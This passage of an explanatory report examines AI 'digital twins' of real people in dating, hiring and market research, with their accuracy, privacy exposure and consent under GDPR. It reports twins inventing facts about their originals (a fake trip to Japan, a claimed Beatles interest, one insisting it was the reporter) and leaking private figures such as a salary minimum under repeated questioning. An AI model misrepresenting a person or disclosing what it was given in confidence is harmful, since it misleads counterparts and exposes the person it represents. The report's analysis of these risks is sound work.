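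If Michael likes nearly everyone he meets and nearly everyone likes Emma, a questionnaire might correctly predict that Michael will like Emma without showing that the two are especially suited to each other. A system can therefore predict matches fairly well by finding out who is popular and who is choosy. Those predictions would be useful, but a user who reads "87% compatible" will probably think the number measures how well they suit that particular person.

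Conversations between twins built from questionnaires would probably not reveal what Joel and colleagues could not find in the answers, although a provider could point out that a questionnaire involves no conversation at all. Joel's explanation, in ScienceBlog's report on the study, is that two people who meet have a shared experience that nobody can predict beforehand. The twins do not have that experience to draw on, and their conversations combine the same answers with a language model's learned patterns of how dates usually go. Twins built from a person's real conversations might capture more of what the answers miss, but the CogniPair test did not use such data.

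### Whether friends can tell a twin from the original

A twin might sound like someone without predicting that person's answers. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this with the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text with two players for up to ten minutes, then decides which is a particular friend and which is an impostor. They discuss an invented emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid unrelated personal questions.

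The twin imitated the lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, a 120-item personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. When the twin competed with another friend who was imitating the author, judges picked the twin as the real author in 7 of 10 games. When it competed with the author himself, judges picked the author in 13 of 20. With so few games, both results are consistent with guessing.

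Ten minutes of text about an elephant may be too little for his friends to identify anyone, so a twin can pass this test without being a close copy of him. In 30 earlier games with only human players, judges picked the right friend 17 times, which is also consistent with guessing. The twin also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model several generations old, and a current model might imitate him better.

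Some judges did notice that the twin used too many emojis and kept repeating the same phrases. One judge called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back, because the author would have. This matters little in a game, but a twin that gives in too easily in a salary negotiation could cost its user money.

The judges had all known the author for at least two years, but a recruiter or a first date has never met the user and can't notice that she would normally have objected. In the games between humans, judges who picked the wrong player still put their chance of being right at 72% on average. A fluent transcript may therefore convince a stranger whether or not the real person would have said anything like it.

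### Exposure and misrepresentation

A twin can harm the person it copies either by accurately revealing what she would keep private or by misrepresenting her to people who believe it. Suppose an employer asks an applicant's twin for the lowest salary she would accept. If the twin correctly answers €48,000, the employer can offer that amount, and she loses the €5,000 she might have gained by negotiating. If it wrongly answers €60,000, the employer may reject her as too expensive without asking her.

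A more accurate twin is less likely to misrepresent the person it copies but more likely to reveal something private about them. A provider therefore can't address both risks by promising more accuracy, and it can't dismiss the privacy risk by admitting that its twins are often wrong. The same twin can do both kinds of harm in one conversation, for example by correctly inferring that an applicant has money problems and then wrongly predicting that she would argue with her manager.

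Twins may misrepresent some groups more than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Richer data can narrow the gap. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points when twins were built from demographics alone and 2.7 when they were built from interviews and surveys. The gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. But people in the groups that twins represent worst would then have to reveal more about themselves than others do to get the same accuracy.

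Correcting a twin's mistake can also reveal private information. A job applicant may have a legal right to have inaccurate data corrected, but if she disputes her twin's prediction that she would accept €60,000, she may have to tell the employer what she would really accept.

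## Who can use the simulated conversations and inferred traits

The provider of a digital twin holds the personality assessment, the inferred traits, the transcripts and usually a record of who asked what, while an employer that asks the twin about salary sees only the answer. Most other recipients get their access through the provider, so how widely the data is shared depends largely on the provider's terms.

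### The provider and its suppliers

Clone's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 30 November, is unusually detailed. Clone Labs builds its model of a user from her computer activity and her past chats with AI assistants rather than from a personality test, but it ends up with similar data. A language model writes short lines about her under headings such as "Unique taste" and "Unique goals". The software also predicts her next message and, in one mode, sends it for her. Clone then uploads a record of whether she accepted, edited or rejected the prediction, and no setting turns this off. The record can include what she wrote instead, so the company can learn about her even when the prediction is wrong.

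The language model often belongs to another company, which receives facts about the user along with each message. Ye and colleagues sent CogniPair's requests to OpenAI. Clone sends some requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to a company hosting the chosen model and may try another host if the first is unavailable, so a user can't know beforehand which company will process her profile. Ipsos, a market research company that builds twins from survey data, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and AssemblyAI as AI suppliers for work that includes creating twins (2025). These suppliers use an environment dedicated to Ipsos, which should keep its data apart from other customers', but their computers still have to process the text.

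Terms vary a good deal between services. The table compares Clone's terms with Ipsos' *Privacy Policy* (2026) for its Canadian survey panel and the *AI & Voice Data Consent* of Matchwell, a dating-twin service that may not have launched.

| | Clone | Ipsos | Matchwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred traits | Describes the lines it learns about taste, goals and personal details | Adds consumer segments bought from other companies to members' profiles | Captures the user's style and vocabulary |
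| Simulated output | Keeps predicted messages and the user's corrections | Defines twins as virtual models that replicate real people | Identifies the twin as AI; the user can review and override its messages |
| AI suppliers and training | Needs explicit consent to train general models for other users on private content; may use de-identified data | Names its AI suppliers | Needs explicit consent to train on identifiable conversations; may use anonymised ones |
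| Deletion | Deletes many records with the account, but its voice supplier keeps the text and audio of spoken replies | Anonymises or de-identifies survey answers after 12 months; keeps the profile during membership | Deletes voice recordings within 30 days of account deletion |

Clone and Ipsos also reserve the right to share personal information for legal reasons or when the business changes ownership. Ipsos promises to ask before it gives personal information to clients, and Clone promises not to sell it.

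Inferred traits can outlast the data they came from. If a Clone user deletes a recorded voice conversation, a line the software learned from it can stay in her profile until 90 days pass without any source confirming it. Ipsos' summary of retention periods lists no period for twins. If a twin keeps a copy of the answers used to build it, anonymising the originals after 12 months would achieve little.

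Clone's policy has no rules for conversations between two twins, because its software doesn't simulate dates or job interviews. A provider that ran such conversations would have to decide who may read a transcript that contains two users' data, and whether one user's deletion request also removes the other's copy. When an employer buys Clone's service, its data-processing contract with Clone overrides the public policy wherever the two conflict, and an employee may never see that contract.

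### Counterparts and strangers

In *Are A.I. Clones the Future of Dating?*, Tan (2024) tried two dating apps that gave other people access to users' clones. Ice let users chat with one another's clones, and Tan's clone could imitate his voice after he uploaded voice memos. Users could tell whether they were chatting with a clone or a person. On Volar, clones went on "first dates" with each other, and users could look in on the conversations. Tan's clone could message hundreds of profiles a week, far more than he would have contacted himself.

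Some of what Tan's digital twin told his dates was false. It claimed a deep interest in the Beatles that he had not taught it, and it told one date that he didn't read books, only articles about tech. After Tan retrained it on a few favourite novels, it described a recent trip to Japan that he had never taken.

People who talk to a twin also leave data behind. *Digital Identity Protection* (Ladjevardian, 2024) explains that Delphi, which builds clones that answer questions in their owners' place, lets an owner either review all conversations with the clone or make its users anonymous. The owner controls this setting, even though the visitor may have typed something private.

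### What a twin reveals under questioning

A twin can disclose the facts it was built from because the software puts them into the text that the model reads before it replies. The provider can add an instruction to that text to keep a fact private. Models usually follow such instructions but sometimes fail to, particularly in long or unusual conversations.

A counterpart can also work out a fact that the twin never states. Suppose an applicant told the provider that her minimum salary is €48,000, and an employer knows only that it lies between €40,000 and €60,000. The employer's software asks her twin whether she would accept €50,000, and the twin says yes. It says no to €45,000 and €47,500, then yes to €48,750 and €48,125. These five answers reduce the width of the range from €20,000 to €625. A human applicant would soon notice the pattern and stop answering. The twin may have no instruction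 to stop, and the employer may be able to restart it with no memory of the earlier questions.

If the applicant never gave the provider a figure, the same questions would produce only the model's guess. The guess would look as precise as a figure the applicant had given, so the employer might rely on it anyway.

The surest protection is to leave private facts out of the twin. In *The AI teammate that this reporter never wanted, but suddenly had*, Nihill questioned a twin of herself that the company Personal AI had built from her published articles. When she asked about anything beyond technology journalism, it replied that it couldn't answer or had nothing relevant in its memory, though it once insisted that it was Nihill herself. A twin built only from published articles has few private facts to reveal, unlike one built from an anxiety test and a list of past salaries.

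### Employers

In the hiring version of CogniPair, candidates upload a résumé and complete assessments, and their twins then sit interviews with twins of hiring managers. In Ye and colleagues' example, Alex applies for a senior software job, and Alex's twin is interviewed by a twin of Sarah, the engineering manager, without Alex taking part. The hiring team receives a report that rates Alex as 89% compatible. Under the heading "Team and Cultural Fit", Alex scores 87% for clarity of communication, 85% for collaboration potential and 81% for value alignment. The report recommends that the company proceed to an offer.

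As in the dating version, some of the scores probably measure the language model more than the person. Alex scores 88% for testing methodology, but GPT-4o could explain how to test a web application while imitating almost any developer. The twin's statement that Alex's work cut loading times by 40% may be another invention, since the figure is missing from the printed profile.

An employer could keep such a report, compare it with other candidates' reports or consult it again for the next vacancy. In their conclusion, Ye and colleagues acknowledge the need for privacy safeguards but don't specify any. The manager, Sarah, is also exposed, because the system models her personality and records module readings as she judges a candidate. Her employer might find this information useful when it reviews her performance.

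Deeper Signals' *A Memo on the Scientific Foundations of a Behavioral Digital Twin* (2026) extends the idea to an entire workforce. The company is developing Ekho, which would contain a twin of each person in an organisation, built from personality assessments. Executives could simulate a restructuring, a succession or a senior appointment and look for conflicts before they happen. The memo suggests running each scenario a thousand times and comparing the outcomes. This averages out the model's randomness, but a twin that wrongly portrays a manager as quarrelsome will tend to do so in every run.

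Deeper Signals also wants to include "dark side" traits (tendencies that surface under pressure or fatigue) because research links them to managerial failure. It expects colleagues' feedback, network data and performance metrics to improve the twins further. The evidence it cites gives little support for judging individuals this way. Personality measures designed for a work context correlate with job performance at 0.12 to 0.25, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews. Even a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance.

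The memo presents Ekho as a tool for spotting risks, not for prescribing strategy, and treats bias audits as essential. It doesn't discuss whether employees could refuse a twin or see what it did in a simulation. That is a large omission, even for a scientific memo about an unfinished product, because the people being simulated depend on the tool's users for their jobs. The company's current prototypes are for small groups such as executive teams and boards, whose members could easily recognise one another in the results.

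### Companies that query twins in bulk

Market researchers usually want answers from many twins at once. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that Simile raised another $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation. Its clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and CVS Health, which used twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth.

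Simile also works with the polling company Gallup. From autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel gave in-depth interviews, which the partners used to build AI agents. They group the agents into topic-specific "agent banks". According to Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, a bank's combined answers to a question are meant to approximate a survey of a random sample. Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers in its published population estimates and promises never to present them as human ones.

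Those limits protect people who read Gallup's polls more than the panel members the agents simulate. Marlar and Ritter don't say what the members agreed to when they gave the interviews, or whether a future client could ask their agents about subjects the members would have refused to discuss.

YouGov's Parallax product gives paying clients access to twins that each correspond to one real member of its survey panel. A partner company, OriginalVoices, runs the twins, and clients can query them from their own AI tools. Clients can check the results by surveying real people, including some of those whose twins answered. These checks make the research more trustworthy, but they require someone to keep the link between each twin and its original. YouGov's *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence* bars anyone from using clients' content or the AI's output to train the underlying models, but it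 doesn't limit what clients may do with the answers.

BluePill (2026) offers a marketplace where companies can recruit from more than 1,000 twins of real buyers. The more clients a marketplace attracts, the harder it is for a buyer to predict who will question her twin.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of personality data reaching an unexpected client began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, paid Facebook users a small sum to take a personality survey through an app. The app also collected data from their Facebook profiles, including the pages they had liked, and similar data about their friends. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, about half the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then assured them that it would not download their names or any other identifiable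 information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to named profiles.

The FTC estimated that 250,000 to 270,000 people in the United States used the app, and that it gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per participant. Kogan's company trained a model on the survey answers to predict Big Five scores from Facebook likes, then applied it to people who had never seen the survey. The company matched the scores to US voter records for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used them to profile and target voters.

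In December 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users. It prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it protected personal information, and ordered it to delete the app's data and everything derived from that data, including algorithms. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, had already agreed to settlements that required similar deletions. Facebook paid $5 billion in a separate case about its wider privacy failures.

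The order is a useful precedent because it covered the inferred scores and the model as well as the original answers. A regulator could use the same reasoning to require a twin provider to delete the twins themselves. But the order came five years after the collection began, and after Cambridge Analytica had entered bankruptcy in 2018. Deletion orders also work poorly against copies that nobody can trace.

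A twin provider could give a client the same kind of information without sharing a data file, by letting the client question a person's twin. A campaign that can question a voter's twin doesn't need her neuroticism score, and the only record of its questions may be in the provider's logs.

### Advertisers

Advertisers often don't need the data either. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's own example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. The boot company pays to reach likely customers, and Meta selects them without sharing the chat with the company.

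When it announced the change, Meta promised not to select advertisements using conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. Users could not opt out and keep using the assistant, though the change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta was using chats that people had typed themselves, but a twin provider with the same business model could also use remarks that a user never made. If a user's twin mentioned an invented trip to Japan, for example, she might see advertisements for flights.

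A promise not to sell personal data therefore doesn't rule out advertising based on that data. Clone also promises not to share personal information for advertising that follows people across different companies' services. A user who wants to avoid all advertising based on her twin would still need the provider to promise not to use her data for advertising itself.

### A buyer of the company

23andMe, which sold home DNA tests, had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer their data as part of a bankruptcy or sale. California's attorney general reminded residents that they could have their data deleted, and the FTC chairman wrote that any buyer should keep the company's privacy promises. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to prevent a sale without customers' express consent. By then, about 1.9 million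 customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale to TTAM in late June, after a court-appointed ombudsman examined the privacy issues, and it closed in July. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policy, to let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, and to notify them before the sale closed.

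The customers did fairly well, but mostly because the case attracted so much attention and the winning bidder had reasons to keep their trust. A small twin provider may fail with far less publicity. Volar shut down in September 2024 when it couldn't raise more money, and Ice later closed its app to the public. Clone's policy permits a transfer in a bankruptcy "subject to appropriate safeguards", but doesn't specify them. A buyer could start questioning working twins immediately, without the laboratories and scientists needed to get much out of genetic data.

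### Courts, police and attackers

Clone may disclose personal information to comply with valid legal process, as most online services do. An investigator could mistake a simulated conversation for a real chat if it isn't clearly labeled. The material used to build the twin may be far more useful to the police than the simulated conversations, especially if it includes an interview about past arrests.

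Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case involving *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered many companies that built software on OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed not to store their data. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. During those months, a twin provider without such an agreement could have deleted a user's transcripts from its own servers while copies remained at OpenAI.

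A service's terms do not stop attackers, who can use one account to reach data about other users connected to it. In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe. A feature that showed customers their genetic relatives then exposed information about 6.9 million people, nearly 500 for each account. A dating service that stores transcripts in both users' accounts would have the same weakness. If a user's twin had gone on 300 dates, anyone who broke into that user's account could read what 300 other twins had said about the people they represent.

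### How much the safeguards help

Role-based access gives each kind of user only the data their job requires. A recruiter might see a candidate's skills but not her neuroticism score, while support staff might see her account settings but no transcripts. The provider should enforce these limits by withholding restricted data from the model. Personal AI's chief business officer, Jonathan Bikoff, told Nihill that he could make a persona behave differently depending on its audience. Such instructions help with tone, but a model given confidential data may still reveal it. Role-based access doesn't stop a manager who is allowed to simulate a reorganisation from using the simulation to find out who is likely to resign.

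Under an aggregate-only rule, clients see results only for groups of twins. This suits market research, but a client can sometimes work out one twin's answer by comparing two groups. Suppose 40 out of 100 employees' twins would leave after a merger. The client repeats the question without one manager, and 39 of the remaining 99 would leave. If the other twins answered as before, the manager's twin must have been among the 40. Language models vary their answers, which hides the difference in a single comparison, but a client can average out that variation by repeating the queries. A provider can set a minimum group size, block groups that overlap too closely and add small random errors to the results. These measures help little with a board of eight people, and an aggregate-only rule can't be applied to hiring, because the employer wants to know about one candidate.

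A twin that runs entirely on the user's own device offers stronger protection. The provider holds no data to sell or to lose in a bankruptcy, and the police would have to seek the data from the user or her device. Few services will find this convenient, because a twin that meets other twins has to send its replies off the device. The counterpart can also still question it. Services that keep only some data on the device protect users less than they appear to. Clone stores much of its data on the user's computer, but it also copies profiles and chat messages to its servers and has no separate control to turn this off. According to its policy, "Local storage does not mean this content is never transmitted."

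Access logs can expose misuse, though they can't prevent it. Clone allows only a few authorised employees to view users' stored content. Each view covers one account, requires a recorded reason and leaves a log entry. This should deter employees from looking out of curiosity, provided that someone independent reads the log. A log of clients' queries would be even more useful if the user could see it. The applicant in the salary example would then see, before negotiating, that the same employer had asked five questions about her minimum pay.

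## What users and other people consent to

An applicant who found those five questions about her minimum pay in a log might object that she never agreed to them. The provider would probably reply that she ticked a box when she signed up. In the EU and the UK, ticking a box counts as consent only if it meets a legal test, and consent to a twin often doesn't meet it.

### The legal test

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a controller to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Consent, the best-known basis, must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove that the person consented and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The UK's version, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), keeps these conditions.

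Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without suffering for it. It usually isn't freely given if a company withholds a service from anyone who won't hand over data the service doesn't need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only for users who turn on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) treat the users' consent as invalid.

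Specific consent covers a stated purpose, and a company with several purposes should let people accept some and refuse others. Informed consent requires a person to know at least who the data controller is, why it wants the data, what kind it will use and that they can withdraw consent. Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

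If a provider relies on consent to process special category data, such as data on health or sex life, the consent must be explicit. In practice, this means that the person agrees to a sentence naming the sensitive data and its use. Agreeing to "I accept the terms" is not enough when a provider asks 22 questions about depression.

### Contract and legitimate interests

A provider that doubts that its users' consent is valid may claim another legal basis, such as contract, which covers processing necessary to give a person what she signed up for. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's highest court read "necessary" strictly, as objectively indispensable. A service that sells simulated dates can't run them without building twins, so contract plausibly covers Emma's twin and its conversation with Michael's. It doesn't cover a shampoo company's questions to the same twin, or processing by Diego's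 insurer if he agreed only to treatment.

Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's own interests don't outweigh it. Keeping a log to detect stolen accounts would easily meet this test. Finding out an applicant's lowest acceptable salary is much harder to justify. Saving €5,000 is a real interest for the employer, but the applicant's pay falls by the same amount, and few applicants would expect a skills assessment to be used this way.

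Neither basis is enough for special category data, which also needs a justification from a separate list. For a commercial provider, that will usually be explicit consent. According to the EDPB, a provider that relies on consent can't switch to another basis, such as legitimate interests, if the consent turns out to be invalid.

### What a user can't know in advance

A person who rates herself on 500 statements such as "I am talkative" doesn't know what the provider will infer from her combined answers, and often the provider doesn't know either. The provider can tell her that it will estimate five traits, but not what a language model might later conclude about her debts, her marriage or her plans to move abroad.

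Agreeing to answer a question is also different from agreeing to let a model answer any later question on one's behalf. Bonagiri and colleagues make a similar point about Diego, a patient who might agree to his clinic using his records without realising that it will simulate how he would react to treatments it never offers him. They argue that his consent to the use of his data does not cover being simulated.

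A provider can reasonably reply that the law requires consent to purposes, so a shop with permission to analyse purchases doesn't have to ask again before every analysis. What a user can foresee therefore depends largely on how narrowly the provider describes the purpose. She can guess most of the questions her twin will face if the purpose is "deciding whether to introduce you to another user", but she has little idea of them if it is "generating insights for our partners".

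CogniPair's adventure game has a more basic consent problem because it works better when players don't notice what it measures. A provider could tell players beforehand that the game scores five personality traits, without saying which scenes affect which trait. Some players would then try to look good, and the game would lose part of its advantage over a questionnaire. The provider could instead show each player her scores at the end and build the twin only if she agrees.

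Researchers have a procedure for withholding information from participants. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't tell the 20 friends in their imitation game that one player was an AI. An ethics board approved the deception in advance, and the team explained it to every participant after the last round. A dating service has no ethics board, and it normally keeps the data for much longer than an experiment lasts.

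Consent also weakens over time. A user who agreed to a twin built from 44 answers may, two years later, have a twin that includes her chats, her corrections and the results of hundreds of simulated dates. The GDPR sets no time limit on consent, but the EDPB advises controllers to renew it at suitable intervals and considers it invalid once the processing has changed considerably. When a twin changes a little after every conversation, it's hard to tell when the processing has changed enough to invalidate the original consent.

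Consent has to be the person's own act. If a provider uses a twin to predict whether the person would object to a new use, the prediction has no legal value as consent, even if the twin lacks the lenient bias that Peng and colleagues found.

### Applicants and employees

The European Data Protection Board considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because people who depend on an employer are unlikely to feel free to refuse. It allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

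Consent to a hiring twin could be valid in theory if applicants could choose an ordinary interview instead and have the same chance of the job. In practice, refusing can count against an applicant even if the employer means to be fair. Suppose applicants' scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The employer knows nothing about those who refuse, so it assumes they would have scored 50, the average. Everyone who expects more than 50 then has a reason to agree. The remaining refusers average 25, so the employer lowers its guess to 25, and everyone who expects more than that has a reason to agree. The guess then falls to 12.5, and as this repeats, the employer comes to treat refusal as a sign of a very low score.

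Real applicants can't predict their scores this well, and some employers would never draw the inference. Still, the pressure to agree grows as more people do, so the option may no longer be voluntary by the time the last applicants decide. An employer could reduce this pressure by keeping the hiring team from learning who refused. The twin and the ordinary interview would then have to produce reports in the same format, which seems difficult but possible.

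Managers such as Sarah, whose twin interviews candidates, are in much the same position. Her employer can assign her to interview people, but her consent to a model of how she judges them means little if refusing would make her look uncooperative.

### Grindr and Replika

Regulators have already punished companies for weak consent and for having no clear legal basis. In December 2021, the data protection authority in Norway, where the GDPR also applies, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million). Grindr had shared users' locations, ages and genders with advertising companies, along with the fact that these people used Grindr. Users of the free version had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the app, which didn't ask them separately about sharing data for advertising. The authority concluded that this was not valid consent.

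It also treated the fact that someone uses Grindr as special category data, because the app serves gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. An appeals board upheld the fine in 2023, as did Oslo District Court in 2024. On a similar dating service, a provider could disclose sensitive data just by telling a client that a certain person has a twin there.

The Italian case concerned Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and fined it €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data at the time of the order. It also found the privacy policy inadequate and criticised the lack of age checks. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the underlying model.

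Although neither company built twins of its users, the Grindr decision makes it risky for a provider to bundle client access into its general terms. The Replika decision suggests that the provider should work out a legal basis for each step before launch. Scoring the assessment, running the simulations, selling the answers and training new models may each need a different legal basis.

### Friends and relatives

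Wellyanto and colleagues built their twin from one author's message archive. He had sent only 38.9% of the messages, and other people wrote the remaining 265,000 or so. The archive covers 2,949 people who had not explicitly consented, including friends (some of whom had died), colleagues and former partners.

The team took more care than a company probably would. Only the lead author read the original messages, which stayed on his own device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand and replaced names with codes before uploading the rest to Google's servers. A human moderator watched every game in case the twin revealed something about a third person, and the team destroyed the processed messages at the end. These precautions limit the twin, which can't reproduce much of its original's life without information about who people are. They also take weeks of work that few users of a paid app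 would do.

Tinder and Hinge limit the problem more simply, by letting users export only the messages they sent. As a result, more than a quarter of the conversations in the archive contain only one side. This leaves out the other person's words, but the user's replies can still reveal private information about that person, as in "I'm sorry about your divorce."

Wellyanto and colleagues explain the harm with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. People share information under the norms of a setting, such as a private chat between two friends, and moving it to a setting with different norms can wrong them even if nobody hacked or leaked anything. Settings differ so much that an early version of the twin based on family WhatsApp messages was polite and reserved, while another based on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious.

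The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so a user can keep and search her old messages without asking anyone. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this household exemption puts her activity outside the law's scope but doesn't grant permission for anything. The exemption is unlikely to cover researchers, and a company that builds a twin from the same messages can't rely on it either, so the company needs its own legal basis for using her friends' data. If a message mentions a brother's arrest, the company must also follow separate restrictions on data about crimes.

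Software that reads message archives is now a mainstream product. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages on a Mac, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that the plugin can also analyse the archive to describe whom the user talks to and about what. The plugin makes the most revealing raw material for a digital twin much easier to use, although it isn't a twin itself.

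Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports strong disagreement about the danger of a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's messages. The security expert Paul Walsh compares it to spyware, because the people he writes to would never learn that another company's software can read their messages. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks the comparison is a little too strong, since the user has to install the plugin and approve its access, but still sees a significant risk. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index and keeps the content on the Mac by default. If the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, the messages in it are stored there too, and ChatGPT may use them in what it remembers about her.

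Those limits protect the user better than her friends, because she controls all the settings. She could already forward a friend's message or take a screenshot, but she would have to choose each one, whereas a search can cover ten years of messages. Tan, the reporter who tried dating clones, uploaded chats with specific people to a coaching app called Amori. According to the NZ Herald version of his article, he asked the AI coach about texts he had sent to a woman he hoped to ask out. She presumably didn't know he was doing this.

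Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to handle consent. A platform could notify the other person in a conversation, let her refuse access to it, and cut off access if she changes her mind. An AI company can't do this reliably, because it has no relationship with her and may be reading a local copy of the messages. The idea seems sound for new messages. For old ones, Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that many people can no longer be reached, and they leave open whether access should require explicit consent or only the absence of an objection. The platform may also compete with the AI company, and could use its users' privacy as a reason to shut it out.

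### Counterparts

People can consent to talking with a digital twin only if they know it is one. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) describes more than 20 versions of a dating app, run by a studio in China for users in the United States, in which three out of four profiles were AI. The company hired real people mainly for video calls. The AI profiles were invented characters, not twins of real people, but someone talking to an undisclosed twin is equally uninformed.

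Researchers can also involve people who never opted in. DateBench, from November 2026, covered five AI models and 1,277 dating-app conversations with such people. Telling them afterwards might be decent, but it would not replace consent, which has to be given beforehand.

A label saying "this is an AI twin" gives the person chatting with the twin a chance to leave. If she stays, she has agreed to a conversation, but not to a personality profile based on what she types. The provider could ask for her consent to profiling separately, or delete her messages when the conversation ends.

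When two twins from the same service talk to each other, the provider can ask both users for consent beforehand, but their answers may differ. If Emma allows the service to store transcripts for a year and Michael allows a week, the service should delete the whole transcript after a week, since neither half makes sense without the other. Keeping it longer would mean relying on Emma's consent to store Michael's data.

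### Proposals for better consent

Bonagiri and colleagues propose layered consent for high-risk twins. The user would decide separately about data collection, modelling, simulation, interventions based on the results, actions on the user's behalf, sharing with others and later reuse. Maya could let her twin draft messages but not send them, and attend meetings but not commit to deadlines. Diego could accept simulations that support his treatment and refuse any that involve his family or an insurer. Both could change their minds later, which biomedical researchers call dynamic consent.

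Three other proposals support this one. Purpose binding would use contracts, data tags, access controls and logs to stop anyone from using a twin for new purposes. People would be able to refuse a twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services. Independent reviewers would examine institutions' risky simulations, even if the institutions don't call them research, and would scrutinize the riskier ones more closely.

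The layers would have helped Maya, whose problem was that her twin made commitments, but they do less for the applicant. She agreed to simulation, for hiring, by this employer, and the question about her minimum pay fits all of those permissions. She would want to restrict the subject. Purpose binding has a similar problem. A data tag can stop an insurer from opening a clinic's file, but a client with legitimate access asks questions in ordinary language, and "How would she cope with a tight month?" could be about resilience or debt. A person, or more likely another language model, has to classify each question. If that model wrongly allows 2% of forbidden questions, a client that asks 1,000 of them will get about 20 answers.

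The definition of high risk is also very wide, since it includes any twin that can shape a person's emotions or choices. Nearly all twins can, so reviewers would have to decide which ones deserve close attention. Bonagiri and colleagues don't settle who these reviewers would be or who would pay them. They list meaningful consent to a constantly updated model among their open questions.

Their strongest proposal may be the right to refuse, because it addresses the weakness that better consent forms can't fix. But it can't help people who don't know they have a twin, and no consent design works if a company never asks for consent. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin", and note that institutions already hold much of the data needed to make one.

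For companies that do ask, the main designs compare as follows.

| Design | What the user decides | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered consent | Which activities to allow | A twin that starts acting or a provider that starts sharing | Prying questions within an allowed activity |
| Consent per use | Whether to allow each query | A few important decisions | Services with many clients |
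| Approval of question types | Which subjects to open, such as pay or health | Hiring, where some subjects favour the employer | Questions that are hard to classify |
| Expiry date | Whether to renew after a fixed period | Outdated twins and forgotten accounts | Misuse before the date |
| Withdrawal | When to stop | Future queries | Answers that clients already have |

Consent per use gives the user the most control in theory, but if 40 clients each ask her twin 25 questions a month, she gets 1,000 requests a month and will soon approve them without reading. If she approved questions by type instead, ten types would take only ten decisions. Approval by type therefore looks like the best addition to layered consent in hiring, provided that sensitive subjects stay blocked until the user allows them. If they were allowed by default, an applicant who blocked questions about pay would reveal to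 the employer that she has something to protect.

An expiry date is easy to set and forces the provider to contact people who have forgotten their twins. Bonagiri and colleagues would retire outdated models but don't set dates. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a test that could help to choose one. The product occasionally asks a friend to guess whether a message came from the user or her twin, and requests new data when the twin has become less like her. Whatever the period, silence isn't consent, so the twin should stop if the user doesn't reply.

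The right to withdraw consent is essential, but people often use it after their data has been processed. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and an employer that has already read a report will still know what it says. Participants in Park and colleagues' Stanford study of about 1,000 people had a right to withdraw, as US rules on research with human subjects generally require. For a twin, withdrawal could mean that the team stops querying the model, removes the interview, or removes it and retrains any model trained on it. Removing the interview is enough if it is only part of the text that the model reads before it answers, as it was for most of the twins in that study. If a provider instead trains one model on many users' interviews, that model may retain traces of the interview of someone who withdraws after the training. A consent form should specify which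 kind of withdrawal it offers, though erasure law may require more.

### Why medical researchers may ask for broad consent

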